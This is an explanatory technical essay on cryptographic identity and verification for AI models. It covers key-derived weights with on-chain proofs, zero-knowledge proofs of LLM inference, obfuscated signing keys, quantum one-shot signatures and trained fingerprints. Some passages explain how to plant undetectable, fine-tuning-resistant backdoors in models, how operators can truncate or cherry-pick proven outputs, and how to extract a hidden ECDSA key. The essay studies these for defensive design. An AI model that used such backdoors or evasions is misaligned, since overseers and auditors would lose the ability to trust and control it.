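Suzuki used SP1, a tool that runs an ordinary program and proves that it ran correctly. SP1's first proof is several megabytes long, so a second stage compresses it to about 1.5 KB for the blockchain. The compression depends on a one-time setup that used secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, so users have to trust that the people who ran the setup destroyed them.

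### Registering the agent

The signing key *sk* is a random string of 32 bytes. The program feeds it into HKDF, a standard function that stretches a short secret into a longer string of random-looking bytes. The program then cuts the 1,664-byte output into 416 four-byte words and converts each word into a weight between −0.25 and 0.25. The same key always gives the same weights, and nobody can feasibly work out the key from the weights.

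The host, meaning the computer that runs the agent, then proves two facts about the same secret key:

*pk* = public key of *sk*, and *WC* = hash(HKDF(*sk*, label))

The label is a fixed piece of text, and *WC* is the commitment to the weights. A program on Solana checks the proof and records *pk* and *WC*. Nobody can later register other weights there under that public key. In a separate timing test, this proof took about 48 seconds.

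The network has only 416 weights. It carries a hidden state of 16 numbers from one step to the next, and at each step it takes in five numbers and outputs five. The weights form three grids: 16 × 5 from the inputs to the hidden state, 16 × 16 from the old hidden state to the new one, and 5 × 16 from the hidden state to the outputs (80 + 256 + 80 = 416).

### One step of the agent

In the main tests the inputs followed a fixed schedule. At step 10 they were 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The step then goes as follows:

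1. The host recomputes the weights from the key and loads the previous hidden state, *h*₉.
2. It computes the new state *h*₁₀ = hardtanh(*W*ₓ*x*₁₀ + *W*ₕ*h*₉), where hardtanh replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. Each of the 16 numbers in *h*₁₀ comes from a sum of 21 products, five from the inputs and 16 from the old state. Multiplying *h*₁₀ by the third grid gives the five outputs.
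3. It makes a proof that the weights have the hash *WC*, that *h*₉ has the hash *c*₉, that *h*₁₀ and the outputs follow from the formula, and that *h*₁₀ has the hash *c*₁₀.
4. It signs the step number and *c*₁₀ with the agent's key.
5. The Solana program checks the proof and the signature. It also checks that *WC* matches the registered value and that *c*₉ is still the agent's latest recorded state. If everything passes, it replaces *c*₉ with *c*₁₀.

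The public sees the outputs, the hashes, the signature and the proof. Making the proof took 39 seconds on average on one consumer graphics card. The host proves the link between key and weights only at registration, because comparing hashes is enough after that.

The signature guards against an outsider who steals a perfect copy of the weights, because the outsider still can't sign. The weight check guards against the operator, who can sign anything. If the operator runs other weights, the hash will be wrong and the program will reject the step, without anyone having to trust a chip.

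### Two days on the test network

Suzuki ran one agent for 166 steps, about one every 20 minutes, over 2.36 days. The host software restarted twice, once after a network outage, and each time the agent resumed from the state recorded on the ledger. The program accepted the registration and all 166 steps. Nobody attacked the agent during the run, so it tested only endurance.

In separate tests that included attacks, the program rejected a step in which a modified host used substitute weights, an old proof that was sent again, and steps with a wrong or missing signature. Suzuki wrote these attacks and held the keys. The tests show that the program applies its checks, but security against outsiders depends on the cryptographic assumptions.

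Another test checked whether different keys produce networks that behave differently. Two agents with different keys received the same inputs for 20 steps, and the distance between their hidden states averaged 0.68. Suzuki had set 0.1 in advance as the smallest average that would count as a difference. In a simulation of 500 such pairs, the lowest average was 0.44. The distance between two hosts with the same key was exactly zero throughout.

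The zero was inevitable, because the same key gives the same weights and the program uses exact integer arithmetic. The other figures are a useful check, since a badly designed derivation could have produced networks that all settled into the same pattern. The zero also means that no observer could tell the original agent from a copy with the same key and inputs.

### Two copies and one next state

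Suppose the operator starts two copies of the agent after step 9 and gives them different inputs. Both start from *h*₉, so both can produce a valid proof and a valid signature for step 10. The ledger puts the two transactions in order, and the first replaces *c*₉ with its own new state. The second still refers to *c*₉, which is no longer the latest state, so the program rejects it.

Suzuki tested this with two transactions that both tried to move an agent from step 3 to step 4. One succeeded and the other failed. Both carried the same new state and differed only in a technical setting, but the program would also have accepted only one if their new states had conflicted, because it checks only the state each transaction starts from.

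The losing copy can't continue from the winner's entry using the ledger alone, because the ledger contains only the hash of the winner's hidden state and the next proof requires the state itself. An operator who runs both copies can transfer the state to the losing copy. In the published tests, anyone with the key could also have recomputed the state, because the input schedule was public.

This is the strongest form of single history so far in an agent that runs its own network, but it covers only what the ledger records. Solana's newest blocks can still change, so a reader should wait until the network marks an entry as final. Whoever holds the key could also register it with another program or blockchain and build up a separate history there. Anyone who found both histories would notice the shared public key, but the protocol has no rule about which one belongs to the real agent.

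The key can also sign ordinary messages, which is a bigger gap. Two copies could sign conflicting statements without recording them in the ledger, so an auditor would have to reject any statement not recorded there.

The operator can also run the network privately on thousands of inputs and submit only the step it likes best. In the core design, the operator chooses the inputs and keeps them secret. A later version requires a registered outside source to sign each input, but in the published runs the operator also held that source's key.

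### What the key controls

Suzuki describes the design as moving trust from hardware and operators to cryptography. That is fair for the link between key and weights, but not for the key itself, which sits unencrypted on a single host. Anyone who copies the key can rebuild the weights and sign as the agent. The operator can do this, so the design fails the exclusive control test.

In one respect, stealing this key does more harm than stealing an ordinary agent's signing key, because its 32 bytes are enough to recreate all the weights. Someone who steals an ordinary agent's signing key still doesn't have its model, and copying a large model means moving many gigabytes.

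Suzuki openly accepts this risk and offers no way to recover from a theft. The owner can only abandon the identity and register a new key, which the ledger doesn't link to the old one. Deriving the new key from the old one wouldn't help, because the thief could do the same. Suzuki suggests splitting the key among several hosts or keeping it in an enclave, as the tee_hee_he team did, though using an enclave would again require trust in hardware, which the design was meant to avoid.

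The weights are also random, and in the core design nobody trains them. Suzuki chose this so that any difference between two agents must come from their keys. But it means the design only stops an operator from swapping one random network for another, neither of which does anything useful.

Suzuki also acknowledges that a network this small doesn't need a proof at every step. The owner could publish the 416 weights with the registration proof, and anyone could then redo each step's arithmetic. Per-step proofs become worthwhile when a model is too large for every verifier to rerun, or when its owner wants to keep the weights secret.

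### New weights from the same key

An extension of the design lets the weights change. The host computes a new set by the rule

*W*(new) = HKDF(*sk*, *n*, *r*)

where *n* counts the changes so far and *r* is a hash meant to summarise the agent's recent history. The host proves that the old and new weights both come from the same key, and signs the change. The Solana program checks that the old hash matches its record and then stores the new one. Suzuki made one such change on the test network and seven in a row off it. Each proof took about 41 seconds.

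This makes continuity clear, since an agent with the same key counts as the same agent and the ledger shows every change of weights. But HKDF's output looks random, so the new weights have no useful resemblance to the old ones, and the network keeps none of its earlier abilities. In effect, the developer has replaced A with an unrelated model and kept the name. Light fine-tuning of a real model would preserve far more.

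The operator can also try many values of *r* and keep the network it prefers, because no proof checks that *r* summarises the agent's history.

### Why a trained model has no key

HKDF sets the model's weights before any training, so they are not fitted to data. To give a trained model this kind of identity, its developer would need to find a key whose HKDF output equals the trained weights.

There is almost certainly no key that produces a given trained network. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. Suzuki's network uses 15 bits for each of its 416 weights, so there are 2⁶²⁴⁰ possible networks, and at most one in 2⁵⁹⁸⁴ has a key. For a language model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, a key would have to match 112 billion bits. An operator could search through keys for a network with some very simple behaviour, but won't find a language model that way.

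To get around this, Suzuki proposes that future work start the agent with weights computed from its key and have the host prove every later training update. The trained weights would then follow from the key and the complete training record.

The proofs would be slow to compute. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a language model was trained, took 15.7 seconds to prove a test of 512 tokens (word fragments) for a model with 125 million weights, and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. At the slower rate, one machine would need about 8,000 years to cover a training run of a trillion tokens. For a large model, a developer could realistically prove only samples of the training.

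After registration, the Solana program only compares hashes and never uses the fact that the weights came from the key. A developer could therefore simplify the design by registering the hash of a trained model alongside an ordinary public key and leaving the rest unchanged.

With HKDF, each key belongs to one initial set of weights, and a thief who has the weights but not the key can't register them under a new name. Using a plain hash instead would lose this protection, and a hundred people could register the same public model under a hundred keys. However, the model could be one that somebody wants to use. It would still be difficult to prove each step of a network with billions of weights.

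### Checking a billion multiplications

A provider can commit to a trained model once and then send a proof with each answer. Running a language model mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, which requires computing very long sums. Many of these proofs use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up.

Take the formula *h*(*a*, *b*) = 2*a* + 3*b* + *ab*. When *a* and *b* can each be 0 or 1, its four values are 0, 2, 3 and 6, and the prover claims that they add up to 11.

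1. The prover adds up over *b* only and sends the result as a formula in *a*, which is *q*₁(*a*) = 5*a* + 3. The verifier checks that *q*₁(0) + *q*₁(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random value for *a*, say 4. Since *q*₁(4) = 23, the prover now has to show that *h*(4, 0) + *h*(4, 1) = 23. It sends *q*₂(*b*) = 7*b* + 8, and the verifier checks that 8 + 15 = 23.
3. The verifier picks a random value for *b*, say 6. Since *q*₂(6) = 50, it checks that *h*(4, 6) = 8 + 18 + 24 = 50.

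A prover who claimed that the sum was 12 would have to send a false *q*₁. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so unless the verifier happened to pick that point, the prover would have to defend another false claim in the next round. The same would happen in each round until the last check failed. Real systems draw the random values from an enormous range, so the verifier is very unlikely to pick such a point. A sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. The final check needs the formula's value at a single point, which the prover supplies from the committed weights along with evidence that it matches the commitment.

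### What a proof costs in 2026

Making the proof still takes far longer than running the model. Sanjaya and colleagues tested an earlier system, zkGPT, on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On a machine with 192 processor cores, the model took 0.09 seconds to process 64 tokens, and making the proof took 147.7 seconds.

Their own system splits the model into 12 parts and proves them at the same time, which cuts proving time to 30.6 seconds. Neighbouring parts share one commitment to the numbers that pass between them, so a dishonest prover can't end one part with one set of numbers and start the next with another. Proving the parts one after another takes 288.5 seconds but reduces memory use from 240 GB to 32 GB.

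Other researchers have produced proofs for much larger models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured three sizes of GPT-2, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an existing system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reached 32 billion parameters on a single GPU. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve system, which handles a model that has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token.

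| Reported by | Model | Text covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 seconds on 32 processor threads |
| Sanjaya and colleagues | GPT-2 | 64 tokens | 30.6 seconds on 192 cores |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one GPU |
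| Solberg, on FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | Windows of 1,024 tokens | About 111 tokens per second on one GPU, in batches of 24 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the systems use different hardware and prove different things. Solberg's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long to make as the answer and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Attestation in protected hardware is far cheaper, but it requires trusting the chip maker, which a proof does not.

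Solberg's system also isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof leaks a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. The system therefore suits open models and auditors, who can handle a 135 MiB proof that takes 19 seconds to check. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are about 18.8 MB.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also describes a check that takes much less computation. The provider commits to all the numbers the model computed, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along a path through the network. The verifier needs about 12 milliseconds. But the provider must also reveal the weights along that path, and the check could miss a change elsewhere in the network.

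### Which model, and how much of its answer?

These proofs need exact arithmetic, but rounding on ordinary GPUs makes results vary slightly with the software and the number of requests processed together. Solberg therefore converts the model to use only whole numbers, and the provider has to serve the converted version. On a standard test text, the converted Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The proof identifies the converted model, so an auditor who has tested the original A can't assume that the test results apply to the converted version.

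Most chatbots also choose among likely words at random, which would let a provider rerun the model until it got a convenient answer. Solberg's proof covers these random choices and ties them to a number the client supplies. The same question and number then always give the same answer, but a provider that writes the question can still try different wordings.

According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check the random choices, and a reply that the provider cuts short still passes as complete. Suppose A writes "I found no faults in B's logs, but half of them are missing." The provider could deliver only the words before the comma, with a valid proof.

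### A proof without a signer

Anyone who holds a model's weights can make a proof of inference, because the proof needs no signing key. With an open model, that includes anybody with enough computing power. A stranger could prompt a public copy of A to repeat "I found no faults in B", and the resulting proof would be as valid as one from A's operator.

A proof of inference therefore passes the model binding test without protected hardware. It fails exclusive control because it identifies the model, not the signer. It also fails single history because two copies of A can produce valid proofs of conflicting answers.

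A signature and a ledger could supply part of what is missing, and Suzuki argues that the two approaches can work together. A would have a registered key and weight hash. Each report would carry a proof of inference, a signature and a reference to the previous report, and the ledger would accept only one successor to each report. An auditor who expects a few reports a year can wait a minute or two for a proof.

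The proof's size is more of a problem. At 135 MiB, it is too large for a blockchain, and Solberg has built only some of the parts needed to compress it. Until compression works, the ledger could store the proof's hash, and the auditor could check the proof. The operator would still choose what A reads and, unless someone else held the key, could also sign on A's behalf.

If the developer fine-tunes A into B, the old proofs remain valid for A, but B needs a new commitment. Fine-tuning uses far less text than the original training, so proving the whole process is more realistic. At the rate that *zkLLMPoT* reports for 13 billion parameters, one machine would take about three days to prove training on a million tokens. The ledger program could require such a proof before letting B use A's key. This would prevent A from being replaced with an unrelated model, which Suzuki's rule allows.

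## Hiding a signing key inside the weights

A proof of inference identifies a model but not a signer, and anyone with access to the host of Suzuki's agent could copy its signing key. A developer might try to solve both problems by building a signing key into a trained model's weights in a form that nobody, including the developer, could extract. Researchers can already put a public key into a network. Hiding a secret key there is much harder, and even a perfectly hidden key would be copied along with the file.

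### A network that checks signatures

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, put a signature check inside a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into two classes. The trainer starts with any classifier *h* and an ordinary key pair. The new network *h*′ treats each input as three parts: some content *w*, a single bit *y*, and a string *σ* as long as a signature. It computes

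*h*′(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = (−1)ʸ if *σ* is a valid signature on (*w*, *y*), and *h*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) otherwise.

An input with a valid signature gets the class that the signer chose, and every other input gets the usual answer.

The theorem assumes that "strongly unforgeable" signature schemes exist, in which an attacker can't even make a second signature for a message that already has one. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption the construction works for every training procedure, and it has two properties:

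- Nobody who can only send inputs to the network and read its answers can tell *h*′ from *h*.
- Seeing many correctly signed inputs doesn't help anyone produce a new one.

Both follow from unforgeability. The two networks differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding such an input without the signing key requires forging a signature. Reading the weights doesn't help with the forgery, although it can reveal that the network contains a signature check.

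Verifying a signature normally takes many steps in sequence, while a network has a limited number of layers. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this by lengthening the signature to include a record of its own verification. Each step involves only a few bits, and the network checks all the steps at once and accepts if they all pass. With some schemes based on lattice problems, four layers are enough.

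The weights contain the public key but not the signing key, so someone who reads all of them still can't sign. With an auditor's public key in its weights, model A could accept only test logs the auditor has signed. But checking someone else's signature gives outsiders no evidence about A, and A still couldn't sign anything.

Anyone who has the weights can also remove a signature check built into them. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) consider a published model that answers only requests signed by its owner, and point out that an attacker can easily find the branch that tests the signature and cut it out. But fine-tuning alone may not remove the check. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rebuilt with one extra layer so that it computes the same function but gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged. Gradient descent measures how the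 output responds to a tiny change in each weight, and the rebuilt network stores its weights redundantly, so changing any single weight doesn't affect the output. A developer would have to undo this redundancy before fine-tuning the network into a useful successor.

### Programs that nobody can read

A neural network can compute anything a digital circuit can, so a developer could build a signing circuit into its weights. The weights would have to contain the signing key in some form, and anyone with the file could look for it. Hiding the key requires program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but is unintelligible to anyone who reads it. *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (Shmueli and Zhandry, 2025) traces the idea of hiding secrets in public software back to Diffie and Hellman in 1976.

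The ideal form of obfuscation is called virtual black-box obfuscation. Anything an attacker could efficiently learn from *O*(*P*), the obfuscated version of a program *P*, they could also learn by sending inputs to *P* on a locked server and reading the answers. In 2001 Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Their counterexamples include signature schemes that are secure in normal use, but whose key can be extracted by anyone who has a working signing program, however well disguised.

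The trick, slightly simplified, adds a rule to an ordinary signing algorithm. If the message is itself a program, the algorithm runs it on several test messages that outsiders can't predict. If the program signs them all correctly, the algorithm outputs the signing key.

This rule is harmless on a locked server. To trigger it, an attacker would have to send a program that can sign new messages, and writing one without the key would amount to forgery. But someone who has *O*(*P*) already has such a program. They can give *O*(*P*) a copy of itself as the message, and it will print the key.

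Nobody would choose this scheme for real use. The result rules out an obfuscator that protects every program, but particular signature schemes might still be safe to obfuscate. A developer would need a proof that the specific scheme in the model stays secure when obfuscated.

Cryptographers have since worked mostly with a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. Under iO, if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. This doesn't by itself guarantee that secrets stay hidden. Suppose *P*₁ stores a key in readable form, while *P*₂ produces the same signatures without revealing it. Then *O*(*P*₁) must hide the key too, or people could tell it from *O*(*P*₂). If no program like *P*₂ exists, as with the trick scheme above, iO doesn't protect the key.

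Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscating their network to hide the signature check, but concluded that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is too weak to guarantee that the check stays hidden. iO guarantees that two obfuscated programs are indistinguishable only if they give the same output on every input, and the networks with and without the check give different outputs on signed inputs.

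### Signing only the model's own answers

A program that signs any message it receives is as useful to a thief as the key, so there is little point in hiding the key inside it. It would be more useful to obfuscate a model *M* and its signing algorithm together, as one program:

*P*(*x*) = *M*(*x*), with a signature on the pair (*x*, *M*(*x*))

Someone who held the obfuscated program could get a signature only on a question paired with the model's actual answer to it. The program would do much the same job as an enclave, but wouldn't need a special chip.

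iO might be strong enough for this if the signing key can be "punctured". Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, illustrate puncturing with a tree of secrets. The secret at the root generates two more, each of those generates another two, and so on. With three levels there are eight secrets at the bottom, labelled 000 to 111. A key punctured at 011 leaves out the root and contains only the secrets at positions 1, 00 and 010. From these one can compute seven of the eight bottom secrets but not the one at 011.

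Suppose an attacker wants a signature on a false pair (*x*\*, *y*\*), where *y*\* is not A's answer to *x*\*. The argument against forgery goes roughly as follows:

1. The honest program never signs (*x*\*, *y*\*). If the developer replaces its key with one punctured at that pair, all its outputs stay the same.
2. By the promise of iO, nobody can tell the two obfuscated programs apart.
3. An attacker who could forge the signature using the first program could therefore also do it using the second.
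4. The second program doesn't contain the information needed to make that signature, so the attacker must fail with both.

A complete proof also has to cover how the public checks the signatures. For their related access problem, Cheng and colleagues prove that if iO exists for the relevant class of models and nobody can forge the owner's permissions, an owner can publish a model whose permission check is infeasible to remove. They also prove that unlimited authorised queries let a sufficiently powerful attacker reconstruct what the model does. That would threaten an owner who sells access, but it matters less for identity, because an imitation of A wouldn't have A's key.

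No one can securely hide a signing key inside a large model's weights today. Muraleedharan and colleagues describe quantum-resistant indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as "largely impractical" and found its overhead too large for their own signature circuits. Another approach, fully homomorphic encryption, lets a computer run a model while its weights stay encrypted. In a talk on *OML*, Cheng puts the slowdown at about 1,000 times. The output is also encrypted, so someone outside the model has to hold a decryption key and can decide which signatures become readable.

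### Hidden keys in practice

Companies already try to hide keys in software that runs on other people's devices, such as payment apps and video players. The field is called white-box cryptography because the attacker can see everything the program does. The 2021 WhibOx contest tested it on ECDSA, one of the signature algorithms in NIST's standard. Designers submitted programs that each contained a hidden signing key, and other participants managed to extract the key from every program.

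Signing keys are especially hard to hide because each ECDSA signature needs a fresh secret number *k*. If *x* is the signing key, *e* the hash of the message and *r* a public value computed from *k*, the main part of the signature is

*s* = (*e* + *r* · *x*) / *k* (mod *q*)

An attacker who runs the program also controls its source of random numbers and could make it use the same *k* twice. A designer can prevent this by computing *k* from the message and a hidden secret. But the attacker can then run the program twice on one message and, in the second run, change *e* to *e*′ in memory after the program has chosen *k*. The two signatures share *k*, so the attacker can solve for both secrets:

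*k* = (*e* − *e*′) / (*s* − *s*′) and *x* = (*s* · *k* − *e*) / *r* (mod *q*)

This is nearly the same algebra that double-authentication-preventing signatures use to punish signers who contradict themselves. The attacker only needs to know where to change one number, not how the program hides its key. A designer can add checks for tampering, but the attacker can try to disable those too.

A key hidden in a neural network isn't secure merely because nobody understands the weights, though that is the most natural argument for hiding it there. Cheng does count low interpretability as a natural defence against people who want to remove something from a model, but low interpretability only reflects what researchers can explain at present. A key is secure against extraction only if every attacker with realistic resources would fail, including attackers who run the model, record its intermediate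 values and change them without being able to explain how it works. Interpretability research will also improve, and a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Training a key into a model in the first place is difficult too. Cheng notes that training can't instil exact, discrete permission codes, while smoother codes that a network can learn are easier to counterfeit. Digital signatures are exact, and a single wrong bit makes one invalid. (Training can instil secret question-and-answer patterns, but those serve a different purpose.)

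Weights can, however, provably hide some secrets. In their second construction, Goldwasser and colleagues use a simple type of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The trainer draws these numbers from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. If certain lattice problems are hard, nobody can detect the pattern, even with all the weights and the training data. But using the secret means adding it to an input, so anyone who sees the input before and after can recover the secret by subtraction. This makes it unsuitable as a signing key, which must stay secret through many public uses.

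### Copies, and whoever made the key

Suppose a developer overcomes these problems and releases A as a perfectly obfuscated program that signs its own answers. Nobody can extract the key, and a signature proves that A's weights gave this answer to this question. But the operator can still copy the file to two machines, give the copies different logs for B, and collect conflicting signed reports.

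Obfuscation can't prevent rollback, repeated runs or doctored logs, because the program has no memory that the operator doesn't control. These attacks work as they do against an enclave.

The obfuscated model would pass the model binding test without requiring trust in a chip maker. It would fail the single history test, and in one respect it would do worse than an enclave on exclusive control, because the file would work on any machine it was copied to, whereas a key sealed in an enclave works only on particular machines. Anyone with a leaked copy could run it and get signatures in A's name.

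In the simplest procedure for setting this up, the developer generates the signing key, builds it into the model, obfuscates the result and deletes the original key. Outsiders can't check that the developer deleted it, and a developer who kept it could sign as A years later without running the model.

A model could not keep a signing key secret from its operator by generating the key while running. Weights are fixed numbers, so the random numbers used to make the key have to come from the surrounding software. An operator who records them can repeat the run and get the same key.

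The developer could generate the key inside an attested enclave, but then everyone would have to trust the hardware again. Alternatively, several organisations could each contribute part of the randomness and jointly compute the obfuscated program without any of them seeing the whole key. That would work if at least one of them were honest, but the computation is already impractical for one organisation alone.

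Auditing the code and training data wouldn't settle the matter either. In the second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor would find nothing wrong, yet the trainer would hold a secret about the finished network. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor could supply the random numbers, or that a group of servers could generate them jointly.

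Fine-tuning raises a similar problem for continuity. If the developer fine-tunes A into B, someone has to build and obfuscate a new signing program for B. That program needs a new key unless somebody kept a copy of A's. So an honest developer who deleted A's key can't give it to any successor, while one who secretly kept it can give it to any model.

### Quantum keys that nobody can copy

*One-Shot Signatures and Applications to Hybrid Quantum/Classical Authentication* (Amos, Georgiou and colleagues, 2020) proposes a signing key that self-destructs after one use. The key is a quantum state, which generally can't be copied. The public key, message and signature are ordinary data, so only the signer needs a quantum computer.

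An ordinary key can't have this property, because it is a string of bits that its holder can copy before signing. Model weights can be copied in the same way, so a key hidden in them can't have it either, no matter how well the developer hides it.

In a toy version of the quantum key, the hash is 1 if a three-bit string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise.

1. The signer prepares a superposition of all eight strings. This is a quantum state that contains every string at once, but measuring it gives only one of them and destroys the rest.
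2. The signer computes the hash and measures only the result. If it is 1, the state now contains just the strings 001, 010, 100 and 111. The public key is 1, and the remaining state is the signing key.
3. A signature on the bit 0 or 1 is any of these strings that starts with that bit. To sign 1, the signer measures the first bit. If it comes out as 0, the state contains 001 and 010, and a further quantum operation swaps them for 100 and 111.
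4. The signer measures the remaining bits and gets, say, 111. This is the signature, and no key is left.

Anyone can check that 111 starts with 1 and has the right hash. In this toy version, anyone can also find a string that signs 0. A real scheme uses a hash function for which nobody can find two strings with the same output. Signatures on both 0 and 1 would be two such strings, so even the person who made the key can't feasibly produce both.

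This last property solves much of the problem of retained keys. A developer who generates a one-shot key can't keep a usable spare, because no two states with the same public key can exist in practice.

The hash must resist collisions and still allow the swap in step 3, which standard hash functions probably don't. The 2020 paper proposed a candidate with a security proof, but the proof contained a serious error and was withdrawn. According to Shmueli and Zhandry, the error didn't reveal an attack, but it left open whether one-shot signatures were possible at all. They then gave the first construction proven secure under widely studied assumptions. It needs iO and one-way functions that resist even attackers with more than the usual polynomial computing time. It also assumes that learning with errors, a lattice problem, is hard. One-shot signatures depend on obfuscation too, because the public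 programs for hashing and swapping must hide the structure that makes the swap possible.

Whoever sets up the system has to be trustworthy as well. In the scheme from Muraleedharan and colleagues at the quantum technology companies BTQ Technologies and QPerfect, a trusted party chooses a secret and publishes obfuscated programs that contain it. Anyone who learned the secret could forge signatures. The detailed circuits they published in 2026 for key generation and signing omit the obfuscation, so the circuits aren't yet secure.

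The hardware requirements are also high. *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (2025) describes a scheme whose key size grows with the square of the security parameter. By the formulas of Muraleedharan and colleagues, a security parameter of 128, a common choice in ordinary cryptography, requires a key of about 32,900 error-corrected qubits. With the larger safety margin that Shmueli and Zhandry recommend, the key would take about 263,000. The signer needs additional qubits to generate the key and has to keep the key's quantum state intact until it signs.

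If such a device existed, A's harness could use it to sign a series of statements. Amos and colleagues describe a chain in which each signature covers the message, a counter and the public key for the next signature. Two copies of A couldn't both extend the chain from the same point, because that would take two signatures from one key. Anyone who received the sixth statement would also receive the first five, with no need for a ledger or witnesses. The auditor would have to know the first public key, or the operator could start a second chain. Someone with only the first five statements couldn't tell whether a sixth retracts one of them.

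This would give the strongest guarantee of a single history of any design here, since it doesn't depend on anyone's records. It does less well on the other tests. The quantum key isn't connected to A's weights, so model binding needs a separate proof or attestation. The operator also has the device and decides what it signs. A is still ordinary software, so the operator can rerun it and use the one signature on whichever answer the operator prefers.

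One-shot keys would make a handover between models much cleaner. Model A's final signature could name the public key of its successor, B, and producing that signature would destroy A's own key, so nobody could keep a copy of A that could still sign at that point in the chain. Amos and colleagues also show how a signer could provably retire a key by signing a dummy message with the counter set to infinity. But whoever holds the device would still choose the successor, and nobody could back up the key, because it can't be copied. If the machine failed before the handover, A's identity would end, even if its developer had made promises about successors.

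## Fingerprints trained into open models

Before releasing an open model, a developer can train it to give odd answers to secret questions. Each secret pair of question and answer is a fingerprint. The developer can later put the questions to a suspicious service and check for the odd answers. Fingerprints often survive changes to the weights, whereas changing a single weight changes the hash of a model file. But fingerprints can only identify a family of models, and they can't sign a message. Nobody can yet hide a working signing key in a model's weights.

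### A licence enforced by secret questions

Cheng and colleagues want developers to be able to publish a model for anyone to run while still getting paid and setting the rules. They call this OML, for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". The ideal version needs obfuscation that isn't practical yet, so they built OML 1.0, which uses fingerprints. It tries to catch people after they run the model without permission, rather than preventing them from running it, which they call "next-day security".

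1. The developer trains secret pairs into the model and gives it to an operator, who signs a licence and puts down a deposit.
2. Each time a customer asks something, the operator requests a signed permission from a central platform, which records the request for billing.
3. A tester poses as a customer and asks one of the secret questions.
4. If the secret answer comes back, the platform looks for a permission covering that question. If there is none, the operator has used the model without reporting it and loses money from the deposit.

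Suppose the operator reports a fraction *α* of its questions and can't tell the tests from the rest. Each test then has a chance *α* of missing the fraud, and *n* tests all miss it with probability *α*ⁿ. With 1,024 tests, an operator who reports 98.6% of its questions has less than a one in a million chance of escaping detection. With 8,192 tests, the same is true of an operator who reports 99.8%. These odds hold only if the model still gives every secret answer, and after fine-tuning it often doesn't.

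Testers could also be dishonest, so they receive only the questions. A tester who wanted to frame an honest operator would have to guess the secret answer.

### Choosing the pairs and training them in

Strings of random words make convenient secret questions because learning them hardly affects the model's normal behaviour, but an operator can easily filter them out. Cheng and colleagues therefore use the first 16 tokens of a paragraph that another model has written in ordinary English as the question, and a random word as the answer.

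Teaching a model to follow a normal sentence with an unrelated word damages its other abilities. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, choose answers that are unusual but sensible. One of their questions is "Documentation is a crucial part of any project, and it's often overlooked until the". The secret answer begins with "final", which fits the sentence, although most models would probably choose another word. They find such answers as follows:

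1. The model lists every possible next token in order of probability.
2. The developer sets aside the most likely tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to at least 80%.
3. The developer picks one of the next three tokens at random.

On average, the original model gave the chosen token a probability of 1.4%. Fine-tuning then raises this probability by minimising

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

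where *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gives secret answer *y*ᵢ to question *x*ᵢ. To protect the model's other abilities, Nasery and colleagues mix in some of the original model's ordinary output as training data. After each training step, they also average the new weights with the original ones, giving the original weights three times as much influence.

An operator can disrupt the secret answers without changing the weights, for example by telling the model to talk like a pirate. Cheng and colleagues tried ten such instructions on a version of Mistral 7B with 1,024 fingerprints, and the model gave the secret answer 47.1% of the time. When they included 20 other instructions in the fingerprint training, the rate rose to 98.1%.

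### Answers fixed by a hash

A dishonest developer could query another developer's public model, record a few unusual answers and present them as its own fingerprints. To prevent this, *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) uses a hash function to choose the answers.

The developer writes a set *Q* of questions, say ten, and a list of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question *q*ᵢ, the developer computes

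*H*ᵢ = hash(*q*ᵢ, *Q*)

The last byte of *H*ᵢ, a number from 0 to 255, selects an answer from the list. Every hash covers the whole set, so changing one question reselects all ten answers. To prove ownership, the developer reveals the questions and the list. Anyone can then recompute the answers and put the questions to the suspect model, and two matches out of ten count as proof.

How often would an unrelated model pass? In the researchers' measurements, models without the fingerprints gave the required answer less than once in 1,000 tries. Ten questions make 45 possible pairs, and the chance of matching both questions in a given pair is about one in a million. The exact probability of at least two matches is

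1 − 0.999¹⁰ − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.0000448

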